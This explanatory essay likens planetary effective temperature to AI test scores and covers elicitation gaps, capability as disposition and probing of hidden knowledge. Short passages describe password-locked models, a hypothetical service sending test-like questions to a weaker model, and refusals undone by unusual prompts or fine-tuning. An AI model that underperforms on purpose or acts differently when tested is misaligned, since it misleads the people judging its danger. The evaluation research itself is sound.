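# Does measured output understate what an AI model can do? A comparison with the effective temperature of planets

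## From emitted radiation to temperature, and from test scores to capability

Whether tests understate what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do is an open question. Researchers test a model by giving it tasks, such as several hundred mathematics problems or a simulated computer network to break into, and counting how often it succeeds. The count describes one occasion, with particular tasks, instructions and time limits, but most readers of a test result want to know what the model can do in general. A model may have stored a fact and still fail to state it because of how the question was worded, or it may fail at long sums only because it had no calculator. If such failures are common, developers and governments that rely on test results to decide whether a model is dangerous will tend to think it safer than it is.

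Astronomers have a similar problem. They can rarely put a thermometer on another planet, so they calculate a temperature from the radiation that the planet sends into space. This effective temperature is lower than the surface temperature when the planet emits less than a perfect radiator would. The difference is 34 degrees Celsius for Earth and about 510 for Venus. Physicists understand why, and they can predict the direction of the error before they know its size. A test score also comes from output alone, so a model might likewise always be at least as capable as its score suggests. Whether that follows depends on why the reasoning works for planets.

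### Black bodies and emissivity

Every object above absolute zero gives off electromagnetic radiation because of its temperature. Physicists measure temperature from absolute zero in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius; water freezes at 273 K. Very hot objects glow visibly, but planets are cooler. According to *Infrared radiation and planetary temperature* (Pierrehumbert, 2011), planets with temperatures between about 50 K and 1000 K emit most of their radiation in the infrared, at wavelengths of 5 to 50 thousandths of a millimetre.

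A black body is an ideal object that absorbs all the radiation falling on it and emits the most thermal radiation possible at its temperature. Its output depends on temperature alone, by the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

F = σT⁴

Here F is the flux, the power leaving each square metre of surface, in W/m² (watts per square metre), and T is the temperature in kelvins. The constant σ is 5.670 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴, according to the US standards institute's table *2022 CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Constants of Physics and Chemistry* (NIST, 2024). At 25 °C a black body emits about 448 W/m². Because F is proportional to the fourth power of T, doubling T multiplies F by sixteen.

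Real surfaces emit less. The emissivity of a body, ε, is the fraction of a black body's thermal radiation that it emits at the same temperature, so the law for a real surface becomes

F = εσT⁴

Water has an emissivity of about 0.96, brick 0.90 and polished silver 0.02. Emissivity can't exceed 1 because, by Kirchhoff's law, a body's emissivity at any wavelength equals the fraction of incoming radiation it absorbs at that wavelength, and a body can't absorb more radiation than reaches it. Kirchhoff's law follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Pierrehumbert explains that if Kirchhoff's law failed, isolated matter at an even temperature could develop hot and cold patches by itself.

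### Effective temperature

Suppose an observer has measured the flux F from a body and does not know its emissivity. The simplest course is to treat the body as black and solve for the temperature. That gives the effective temperature, T_eff: the temperature of a black body that would emit the same total radiation per unit area as the body observed. By this definition F = σT_eff⁴. But F is also εσT⁴, where T is the true temperature, so

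σT_eff⁴ = εσT⁴

The constant σ cancels, and taking the fourth root of both sides gives

T = T_eff / ε^(1/4)

Since ε cannot exceed 1, its fourth root cannot either, so the true temperature is never below the effective temperature. The two are equal only for a black body.

The fourth root greatly reduces the error in the inferred temperature. A body that emits half of what a black body would (ε = 0.5) is 19% hotter than its effective temperature. If it emits only a tenth (ε = 0.1), it is 78% hotter. The loss has to reach 99% before the true temperature is about three times the effective one. Polished silver comes close to that loss. A silver plate in a warm room, at 300 K, emits only as much as a black body at 113 K. An observer who measured only its radiation would infer that it was colder than any place on Earth.

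Percentage errors in measuring the flux shrink in the same way, to about a quarter of their size in the calculated temperature. If an instrument reads the radiation 4% too low, the calculated temperature is only about 1% too low.

### Earth worked through

NASA's *Planetary Fact Sheets*, in the archived versions that K. M. Aye compiled in 2025, give the sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun as 1,361 W/m², measured on a surface that faces the Sun directly. Earth intercepts as much sunlight as a disc of area πr², but its surface area is 4πr², so the average over the globe is a quarter of that figure, or 340 W/m². Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30% of this, a share called the planet's albedo. The remaining 238 W/m² warms the planet.

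A planet that holds a steady temperature must lose energy as fast as it gains it, and in the near-vacuum of space it can do so only by radiating. If Earth sent out its 238 W/m² as a black body would, its temperature would be

T = (238 / 5.670 × 10⁻⁸)^(1/4) ≈ 254.5 K

The fact sheets list 254 K, which is −19 °C. The average temperature of the surface is 288 K, or 15 °C.

At 288 K, Earth's surface emits about 390 W/m², as a black body would, but only 238 W/m² leaves for space. A planet's effective emissivity is the radiation it sends to space divided by what a black body at its surface temperature would emit, which for Earth is 238/390, or 0.61. Putting 0.61 back into the formula recovers the surface temperature, since 0.61^(1/4) is 0.884 and 254.5 K divided by 0.884 is 288 K.

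Satellites provide a check on the outgoing figure. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter from the United Nations' climate science panel (IPCC), puts the thermal radiation leaving Earth at 239 W/m², give or take 3. That uncertainty is about 1.3% of the flux, which makes the effective temperature uncertain by less than 1 K.

Very little of the loss happens at the ground. Oceans, forests and most soils are nearly black in the infrared, and the average emissivity of Earth's surface is about 0.95. That alone would make the surface about 3 K warmer than the effective temperature, but the actual difference is 34 K. The rest of the loss happens in the atmosphere. Water vapour, clouds and carbon dioxide absorb much of the infrared radiation from the ground. They also emit infrared, but from higher, colder air, which emits less.

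Smith (2008), in *Proof of the Atmospheric Greenhouse Effect*, reduces this to a model with one thin layer of air. The layer absorbs a fraction f of the radiation the surface emits, then emits the same amount, half upward and half downward. The radiation reaching space is therefore the surface's emission multiplied by 1 − f/2. For an effective emissivity of 0.61, the layer must absorb 78% of the surface's radiation (f = 0.78). A single layer can at most halve the output, which happens when it absorbs everything (f = 1).

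In the real atmosphere, the loss depends on wavelength. Pierrehumbert compares satellite measurements of Earth's infrared spectrum with black-body curves. At wavelengths of roughly 8 to 12 micrometres, the air is nearly transparent, except where ozone absorbs infrared, and the planet radiates at close to the temperature of the ground. Around 15 micrometres, carbon dioxide is opaque, and the radiation that escapes comes from much colder air. Apparent temperatures across the spectrum range from about 220 K to 285 K, and the effective temperature combines them into a single value.

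An effective temperature is therefore a fairly good measurement of the temperature of the layer from which radiation escapes. It is inaccurate only as a measurement of the surface temperature. Similarly, the Sun radiates roughly as a black body at 6000 K, although its interior is at many millions of degrees, because light can escape only from its outer layers.

### Venus

Venus receives almost twice as much sunlight as Earth, 2,601 W/m², but reflects 77% of it because its clouds are so bright. Averaged over the globe, it absorbs about 150 W/m², less than Earth does. A black body that emitted that amount would be at 226.6 K, the figure in the *Planetary Fact Sheets*, but the surface of Venus is at 737 K.

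A black body at 737 K, the surface temperature of Venus, emits about 16,700 W/m². The effective emissivity of Venus is about 0.009, so less than 1% of that amount leaves the planet. Taking the fourth root reduces the effect of this loss on the temperature estimate, but the true surface temperature is still more than three times the effective temperature.

Effective temperature also puts the planets in the wrong order. Venus has an effective temperature 27 K lower than Earth's, but its surface is 449 K hotter. Pierrehumbert writes that, as far as one can tell from infrared spectra alone, Venus at night is about as cold as Mars by day. Scientists know its surface is hot because microwaves pass through its atmosphere almost unhindered and spacecraft have landed there. Each planet's effective temperature is a lower limit on its surface temperature, but these limits do not show which surface is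 hotter unless the gap between the two temperatures is similar on both planets.

### Radiation emitted and sunlight absorbed

The calculation for Earth started from the sunlight the planet absorbs, so strictly it gives the equilibrium temperature, which is the temperature of a black body that emits as much energy as the planet absorbs from its star. The Planetary Data System's *Heat Balance*, a NASA reference page, gives the formula for a spherical planet as T_eq = [(1 − A)S / 4σ]^(1/4), where A is the albedo and S the incoming sunlight. The effective temperature is calculated from the radiation the planet emits. People often use the terms interchangeably, and the two temperatures are equal as long as the planet absorbs and emits energy at the same rate.

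Earth currently absorbs slightly more energy than it emits. The IPCC estimates the difference at 0.79 W/m² for 2006 to 2018, which puts Earth's effective temperature about 0.2 K below its equilibrium temperature. Satellites cannot measure such a small difference directly, so researchers add up the heat that accumulates in the oceans, land, ice and air. The oceans take up 91% of it.

On Jupiter the difference is large and has the opposite sign. The textbook chapter *The Global Energy Balance* gives 103 K as the temperature computed from absorbed sunlight and 130 K as the measured emission temperature. By the fourth-power law, Jupiter emits about two and a half times as much energy as it absorbs, and the surplus is heat from its interior. An estimate of Jupiter's output based only on absorbed sunlight would miss more than half of that output.

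Effective temperature resembles a test score because both are based on measured output. An estimate of a model's abilities based on the data and computing power used to train it would be more like an equilibrium temperature.

### Uneven surfaces

The formula T = T_eff / ε^(1/4) treats a body as if it had one temperature throughout. This is a poor approximation for the Moon, which has no air to carry heat from its day side to its night side and whose surface temperature ranges from about 100 K to 373 K. Smith lists an effective temperature of 270 K for the Moon and an average surface temperature of 253 K, so the supposed "lower limit" is 17 K above the actual average.

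A planet's average temperature is lower than its effective temperature because the radiation it emits depends on the fourth power of temperature. If one half of a black body is at 350 K and the other at 100 K, its average temperature is 225 K, but it emits as much as a uniform black body at 295 K because nearly all its radiation comes from the hot half. Smith proves the general case using Hölder's inequality, which implies that the average of T can never exceed the fourth root of the average of T⁴. For a planet that always keeps the same face to its star and moves no heat around, the average temperature is only 0.566 of the effective one. With Earth's sunlight, that would mean an average of 144 K and an effective temperature of 255 K. In Smith's model of a rotating planet, the difference can be as small as 1%, but the average always remains below the effective temperature.

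| Body | Temperature from the radiation balance (K) | Average surface temperature (K) | Implied effective emissivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 226.6 | 737 | 0.009 |
| Earth | 254 | 288 | 0.61 |
| Mars | 209.8 | 214 | 0.92 |
| Moon | 270 | 253 | 1.30 (impossible) |

The figures for the Moon are Smith's, and the other temperatures come from the fact sheets. The last column is the fourth power of the ratio between the two temperatures. No real body can have an emissivity of 1.30. The Moon's value comes out that high because a simple average is the wrong temperature to put into the formula.

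The effective temperature is a lower limit on the fourth-power average of the surface temperature, and some part of the body must be at least that hot. On Earth and Venus, the loss of radiation in the atmosphere has a much larger effect than the unevenness of the surface temperature, so the effective temperature is also a lower limit on the ordinary average.

### Language models and their scores

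A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The user types a question or instruction, called a prompt, and the model generates a reply. The same model can answer exam questions, translate, or write computer programs.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. The score measures performance, which is what the model did on that test. Capability is what the model would do on a kind of task under stated conditions, whether or not a test has shown it.

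Scores depend a good deal on how testers run the test. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, extra computation or further training to bring out a capability that a model already has. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 mathematics problems when it must reply with only a number. It solves 60 when told to write out its working, and 70 when also given a calculator. The model's elicitation gap in a test is the difference between its score in that test and its score under the best elicitation known. If nobody knows of a better method, the gap in the number-only test is 30 points.

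The elicitation gap depends on what testers know, so it can change even when the model and the test do not. If somebody finds next year that a differently worded prompt brings the same model to 80, the elicitation gap of the old test grows to 40 points. A measured gap is therefore limited by testers' skill at eliciting the model's abilities. Astronomers do not have this problem, because they can calculate what a black body at 737 K would emit without having to find one.

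A model's capability corresponds to a planet's surface temperature, and its answers correspond to the radiation that reaches space. The score corresponds to the effective temperature, which is calculated from the output as if nothing had been lost on the way. A vague prompt or a missing calculator causes such a loss, as the atmosphere does for a planet.

### The argument

Written out as an argument, the comparison has three premises.

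**Premise 1:** The channel between the hidden quantity and the measurement can lose output but cannot add any.

**Premise 2:** Output rises with the hidden quantity by a known law.

**Premise 3:** The hidden quantity is one definite thing, whatever the method of measurement.

**Conclusion:** Measured output gives a lower limit on the hidden quantity.

If a planet's surface has the same temperature T everywhere (Premise 3), its flux F is at most σT⁴ (Premise 1). By definition, the effective temperature T_eff satisfies F = σT_eff⁴, so σT_eff⁴ is at most σT⁴. A black body with a lower output has a lower temperature (Premise 2), so T_eff is at most T.

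Premise 1 holds for thermal radiation because emissivity cannot exceed 1. It does not cover reflected sunlight, so an instrument that also picked that up could read too high. In a test of a language model, the channel is everything between the model's ability and the final score, including the prompt, the time limit and the grading. The channel can lower the score in many ways. For example, a grader may reject a correct answer because it came in an unexpected format. It is much less clear what would prevent the channel from raising the score above what the model's ability warrants. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model with no relevant ability will score about 25% by guessing.

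Premise 2 claims both that more of the hidden quantity means more output and that the exact relation between them is known. Astronomers need the exact relation to convert watts per square metre into kelvins. Nobody has an equivalent of σT⁴ for test scores, and a model that scores 80% is not obviously twice as capable as one that scores 40%. If only the first claim holds, we can still conclude that the model is at least as capable as a reference model that gets the same score while showing everything it can do. In physics, the reference is a black body, which soot approximates fairly well with an emissivity of about 0.97. It is hard to say what the reference would be for language models.

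Venus is good evidence that Premise 3 holds for planets. The infrared reading was far too low, but the surface did have a temperature to measure, and microwave measurements and landers both showed that it is extremely hot. When a language model does well on one mathematics benchmark and badly on another, the two scores may be partial measures of a single ability. They may also measure two abilities that people call by one name, in which case there is no single capability for the scores to understate. The Moon shows that even physicists have to specify which average temperature the limit applies to.

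Even if all three premises hold for a test, the result is only a lower limit and doesn't determine how large the shortfall is. The effective temperatures of Venus and Mars differ by just 17 K, but the surface of Mars is 4 K warmer than its effective temperature, while the surface of Venus is 510 K warmer. An astronomer can't tell the small shortfall from the large one using total emitted radiation alone. That also requires the effective emissivity, which has to come from another measurement. Similarly, a model that scores 40% might reach 42% under better conditions, or it might reach 95%.

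## What a capability is and how it differs from a score

Premise 3 was that the hidden quantity is one definite thing, however it is measured. This is easy to accept for planets, because the ground on Venus is at 737 K whether or not a lander is there to record it. It is less straightforward for capability, because a claim that a model that scored 40% could have scored 95% is about conditions nobody has tried, and it is not obvious what would make that claim true.

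### Capabilities as dispositions

A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even though nothing is breaking it, because it would break if somebody struck it hard enough. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. It consists in what a thing would do in certain circumstances, which may never arise. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that capabilities are dispositions too. They write a disposition as

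p(v | π, θ)

A capability is the probability of a behaviour v, given the circumstances π and the hidden properties θ of the system. Fragility in a glass can be described the same way, where v is breaking, π is the force of the blow, and θ is whatever in the material makes it weak. An engineer measures fragility by varying the force and recording how often glasses of that kind break. For a model that multiplies numbers, v is a correct answer and π includes the number of digits. Measuring this capability produces a curve that shows how success falls as the number of digits increases.

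Voudouris and colleagues define capabilities as dispositions that vary with the demands of the task, and propensities as dispositions that vary with incentives. Demands make a task harder, as extra digits do in an arithmetic problem. Incentives change how inclined a system is to attempt the task, and they include a user's stated motive or signs that somebody is monitoring the conversation. A model that explains a dangerous procedure to a self-described teacher but not to an angry stranger has the same capability in both conversations, but a different propensity to use it.

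They argue that, by this standard, benchmarks measure neither. Suppose a model gets 99% of two-digit multiplications right, 60% of four-digit ones and 3% of six-digit ones. It would score 54% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but 95% on one with nine two-digit questions for every four-digit question. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, makes the same complaint about maze-solving tests and prefers to report the largest maze a system can reliably solve, because that size does not depend on how many easy mazes the tester included.

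Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark score to measuring the temperature of tea without any theory of heat. Someone dips in a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and some marked tubes of unknown liquids, finds that five of the eight indicators react, and reports the temperature as 62.5%. The number tends to be higher for hotter tea, and a benchmark can likewise show which of two models is better. But a different set of indicators would have given a different number for the same cup.

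Their alternative requires a theory of what makes tasks hard for language models, which they acknowledge nobody has yet. The alternative also changes what Premise 3 can mean. They allow that π may include the clarity of the prompt and the tools available. If so, a poor result with a vague prompt and a good result with a clear one are two points on the model's response curve. The whole curve may be definite, but no single point on it is *the* capability that the other points understate.

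### Competence and trying

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. People who know English well sometimes say "swimmed", and they lose track of long sentences because their memory is limited. Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, following the example of research on infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stare longer at objects that seem to float than at objects that rest on something. They have some grasp of gravity but lack the motor control to show it.

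Removing an obstacle does not always reveal hidden knowledge. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone takes this as better evidence of a missing competence than a failure to speak would have been, because the researchers had already removed the obvious obstacle.

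It is hard to decide which limits are only obstacles to showing a capability. Chomsky's followers treat limited human memory as one such obstacle, so they count a speaker as competent to understand sentences far longer than anyone could follow. If we set aside enough of a language model's limits in the same way, we could credit it with nearly any capability. Firestone himself notes that theorists still dispute the exact status of the distinction.

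In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer a more testable definition. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". They count only the trained network as the model, and treat the prompt and the procedure for choosing each word as background conditions. The model has the capability if, under some set of background conditions, it succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X.

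They propose a behavioural test of whether a model is trying, which does not assume that the model has intentions. The output should change when the tester alters something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the tester alters something irrelevant. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "+" becomes "plus". A model instructed to reply 57 to everything would fail this test.

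This definition can greatly change a result. Suppose a model refuses 60 questions out of 100 and answers 36 of the other 40 correctly. Its score is 36%, but it succeeds on 90% of the questions it tries. The higher figure may overstate its ability, since it might have attempted only the easy questions. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on such a narrow range of attempts.

They also recognise a problem with models that never attempt a task. Developers commonly use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples or ratings, to make models refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly reduces how often a model tries and leaves its ability intact. But if no prompt could ever make the model try after this training, it would be strange to insist that it still had the ability. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a dancer who dances well except when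 she tries to, because nerves then make her flail. One remedy is to say that an agent has an ability only if some action practically available to it would lead to success. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce it.

### Masks and finks

On the simplest account of dispositions, a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, rejects this account and credits the refutation to C. B. Martin. In Lewis's example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a spell that will toughen it the moment anything strikes it. The glass is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish when put to the test.

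The lack of a disposition can also be finkish. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Anyone who tested the wire would find current, even though the wire was dead until the test.

A mask, by contrast, leaves the object unchanged. Thick packing keeps a glass from breaking when somebody drops the box, but it does so by blocking the process that would have led to breaking, not by changing the glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) also describes mimics, such as a styrofoam dish that would come apart if struck, but only because a man who hates the sound of styrofoam would rush over and tear it up.

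The atmosphere of Venus is a mask because the surface stays hot underneath it. A planet would be finkish if its surface cooled whenever an instrument pointed at it. A content filter, a separate program that blocks a model's harmful answers, is also a mask, as Harding and Sharadin argue. Some philosophers reply that a glass wrapped in packing is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Lewis answers a similar objection about finks by arguing that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions, so a glass protected by a fink is as fragile as an unprotected one from the same production line. Exactly duplicated glasses are an idealisation, but developers can copy a language model exactly. If one copy runs behind a filter and another runs without it, it would be odd to say that the two copies differ in what they can do.

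A trained refusal is a harder case because training changes the model, so the models before and after it are not duplicates and Lewis's argument does not apply. The better evidence for calling such refusals masks is that they are easy to overcome. Harding and Sharadin point out that unusual prompts get around them and a little further fine-tuning undoes them.

A bad prompt often doesn't call on the capability at all, much like a blow that misses a fragile glass. If a user types "4817 6293" and the model continues with a third number, nothing has blocked its multiplication, because the user didn't ask it to multiply. Such a prompt is neither a mask, which would stop the capability from showing, nor a fink, which would remove the capability when it was called on.

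True finks are rare among language models, because a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while it answers. Even a password-locked model, which performs poorly unless the prompt contains a given string, has the same parameters with and without the string. A closer match would be an online service that passed any question resembling a test to a weaker model. Finkish *lacks* are much more common. A tester who puts worked examples into the prompt, or trains the model on the task before measuring it, may be giving the model an ability it lacked, much as Martin's device makes the dead wire live. The high score that follows is genuine, but more thorough elicitation does not always give a more accurate measure of what the model could do beforehand.

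### One task, six cases

The task of multiplying two four-digit numbers shows where the difficulty arises. For example, 4,817 × 6,293 is 30,313,381.

If a model gets nearly all such products right when a user simply asks, it has the capability on any of these accounts. It probably hasn't memorised the answers, since there are 81 million possible questions.

Now suppose it succeeds only when the prompt tells it to write the answer backwards, starting with the last digit. This instruction is the same for every question and contains no facts about multiplication, so the model must have been able to multiply already. A prompt that set out the whole method of long multiplication would be weaker evidence, because the model might just be following the method it had read. In the first case, the model's ability to multiply is latent but not present under the definitions in *The Master Key Hypothesis*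 (2026). A capability is present only if performance holds up across similar prompts, which this model's does not, and it is latent if prompting or direct adjustment of the model's internal activity can bring it out.

A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries is doing much better than chance, since there are 90 million eight-digit numbers. It might carry out the whole multiplication on rare occasions. Or it might always work out the first two digits and the last two, which are the easiest, and guess the four in between. It would then also succeed once in 10,000 tries, but without ever carrying out the whole multiplication. A tester could use the wrong answers to tell the two cases apart, because in the second case they would all begin with 30 and end with 81.

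*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as a probability of success within a computing budget. It sets a low threshold below which success is practically impossible and, to exclude lucky guesses, a higher one above which success is reliable. Between the two, it is misleading to say either that a model "can" or that it "cannot" do the task. The right threshold depends on the task. A success rate of one in 10,000 would make a calculator useless, but it may be too high for instructions to make a weapon, especially if a user can easily repeat the request and recognise a correct answer.

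With a calculator, the model gets every product right. Voudouris and colleagues treat a model with tools as a different system from the model alone, just as a glass in a protective box differs from the glass. The model and calculator together can multiply, while the model's own capability is to recognise a multiplication problem, type it in and copy out the result. Similarly, the ten points that the imaginary model in the previous section gained with a calculator, rising from 60 to 70, belong to the elicitation gap but are not evidence that it could do the sums unaided.

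In the fifth case, the model fails until somebody trains it on a single example. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model has learned from such training. Before the model trains on each example, they record the improbability it assigns to the correct answer, in bits. An answer with a probability of one in 2ⁿ counts as n bits. They subtract the fully trained model's average number of bits on new questions from each of these values, then add up the differences. The total, called the excess description length, estimates how much useful information the model absorbed.

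A model that considers all eight-digit numbers equally likely needs about 26.4 bits for each answer. Suppose it needs 0.4 after training, and the whole improvement comes from the first example. The total improvement is then 26 bits, about the size of three letters in a text file. That is too little to describe a method of multiplication, but it may be enough to select one of several things the model can already do. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that one example can remove a lot of uncertainty about a rule, and that the earliest gains in training may come only from learning the format of the answers.

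If the number of bits needed per example instead falls steadily over 10,000 examples, the average difference is 13 bits and the total is 130,000. That looks like teaching, just as we would not say that a person who speaks Mandarin after years of lessons could speak it all along. But the number of examples alone does not settle whether the model already had the capability, because the measure depends on the training method. A poor method might need 10,000 examples to bring out what a better one could with ten. A test before training would not settle it either, because a latent capability and an absent one may produce identical scores, as Donoway and colleagues note.

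### Where elicitation ends

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) try to separate two effects of training. Elicitation makes behaviour the model could already produce more likely, while creation lets it produce new behaviour. The type of training doesn't determine which occurs. Training on human examples can teach something new, and training by reward, which people often describe as discovery, may only make a rare answer common.

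In the reward case, they show that the ideal result of training is

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R / β) / Z

Here p₀ is the probability that the original model gives answer y to question x, q is its probability after training, and R is the reward for the answer. The constant β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to the original, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer against a wrong one by exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in reward. To raise a success rate from one in 10,000 to one in two, ΔR/β must be about 9.2. To reach one in two from one in 100 million, it must be about 18.4, only twice as much.

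The formula cannot raise a probability of zero, but mathematically this excludes almost nothing, because language models give some tiny probability to almost every string of text. In practice, a trainer can't reward an answer that never appears. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries needs about 10,000 attempts on average to produce a right answer, while one that succeeds once in 100 million tries needs about 100 million. Li and Liu therefore define what is within reach by finite budgets for sampling, search and training, so their line between elicitation and creation depends on the size of those budgets.

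### Scores alone, or capability within a budget

One response is to stop treating capability as a hidden quantity. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) comes close to this in practice, since it defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test questions. On a fully deflationary view, there are only scores under stated conditions. The six cases support this view better than one might expect. Once we know that the model multiplies correctly once in 10,000 tries without tools, and always with a calculator, it is hard to say what further fact the word "capability" would add. Burden discusses the related "fallacy of reification", the mistake of treating an abstract idea as a concrete thing.

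But scientists use many quantities that they can't observe directly, such as gravity, and Burden argues that such a quantity is justified largely by predicting new results. People usually test a model to learn what it will do for other users, with other prompts, and sometimes on tasks too dangerous to try. Past scores are evidence about these untested conditions only if some property of the model carries over to them. The deflationary view is right that a single number may not capture this property, but that is no reason to think the property doesn't exist.

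Capability is better defined relative to a stated budget of effort and access, as the highest success rate that anyone could get from the model on a task without exceeding that budget. One budget might allow an hour at a chat window, and another might allow a copy of the model's parameters and a thousand training examples. The highest rate has a definite value for each budget, even though nobody can try every method to find it, so premise 3 holds in this weaker form.

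The choice of view changes what two common claims mean:

| View | "The score understates the capability" | "The capability was latent" |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | Success is more likely in other relevant circumstances than in those of the test | The model already had the properties needed for success, but the test did not bring them out |
| Deflationary | The model scores higher under some other stated conditions | Somebody later obtained a higher score under different conditions |
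| Relative to a budget | Some method within the stated budget would give a higher score | Success was possible within the stated budget, but not within the smaller budget of the test |

The budget has to exclude help that does the task itself, such as a prompt that contains the answers. It also has to be limited, because almost any large model could learn to multiply with unlimited training, and the definition would then hardly distinguish one model from another. Within those limits, the right budget depends on why somebody is asking. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, whereas teaching a model a capability from scratch takes more resources.

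A larger budget can't lower capability, because nobody has to use all of it. Leaving aside luck and measurement error, a score achieved within a small budget is therefore a lower limit on capability within any larger budget that includes it. A score achieved within a larger budget doesn't set a lower limit for a smaller one. For example, a model that scores well with a calculator may score worse without one. If a developer tests a model through a chat window and then publishes its parameters, outsiders will have a larger budget than the testers had, and the published score may be far below what they can achieve.

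## Facts that models store but fail to state

Short factual questions are the simplest place to look for a gap between what a model stores and what it outputs. "Which company makes this bus?" has one right answer and needs no tools or planning. If a model gets it wrong, either the fact is missing from its parameters or the model stores it but fails to produce it. A test score counts both as errors. Astronomers settled a similar question about Venus by measuring microwaves as well as infrared. Researchers can also take a second kind of measurement of a language model, by inspecting the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

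### Hidden states

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The model uses the final layer's hidden state for the last token to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

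To find out what the hidden states contain, researchers train a classifier, often called a probe, on them. They collect hidden states for many answers they have already marked right or wrong, then fit a weight to each number in a hidden state so that the weighted sum tends to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones. If the classifier also works on new answers, the hidden states carry information about correctness, though the model may not use that information when it writes.

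### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used such a classifier to compare what models hold with what they express. A single reply is a poor measure of knowledge, since it can vary with wording and chance. They measured instead how well a model's numbers separate right answers from plausible wrong ones. Every candidate answer to a question gets a score, and the model's knowledge of the fact is

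K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

The value of K depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities. The first was the probability that the model would write the answer, and the second was that probability adjusted for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model the answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of a yes. The internal score came from a linear classifier on the model's hidden states. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external score.

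One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine of the same name. The candidates for the model Gemma 2 included two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
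| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

When answers are ranked by how likely the model is to write them, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so K is 3/8. When the model rates answers it is shown, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K rises to 5/8. The classifier ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1. K depends only on the ranking, though, and the classifier gave "Volvo Buses" slightly less than an even chance of being right.

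The full experiment tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are all hard to guess. For each question, the researchers took the model's most probable answer and 1,000 random samples, and had a different language model mark them. For the 64% of questions where the model had not produced the reference answer, they added it. The internal K was higher than the best external K for every model and every kind of question.

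The average gap was 40%, with 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. These figures are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a gap of 40%. They do not mean that 40% of the models' facts were hidden. Llama's gap was small largely because it was good at judging answers shown to it. The gap would have been much larger if the researchers had measured only how likely Llama was to write the right answer.

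### Right answers that never came out

For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that no other correct wording had appeared and that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in its samples.

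A tester could turn only a little of this hidden knowledge into a higher score. On average, the models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the classifier choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% only when the researchers added the right answer to the samples wherever the model had not produced it.

If capability depends on the resources available, the rise to 23.7% counts for anyone who can draw 1,000 samples and has access to the hidden states. The rise to 32.0% required somebody to supply the answer, so it does not count. The model stores those facts in the sense that its hidden states distinguish the right answer, but no method in this experiment got the model to state them.

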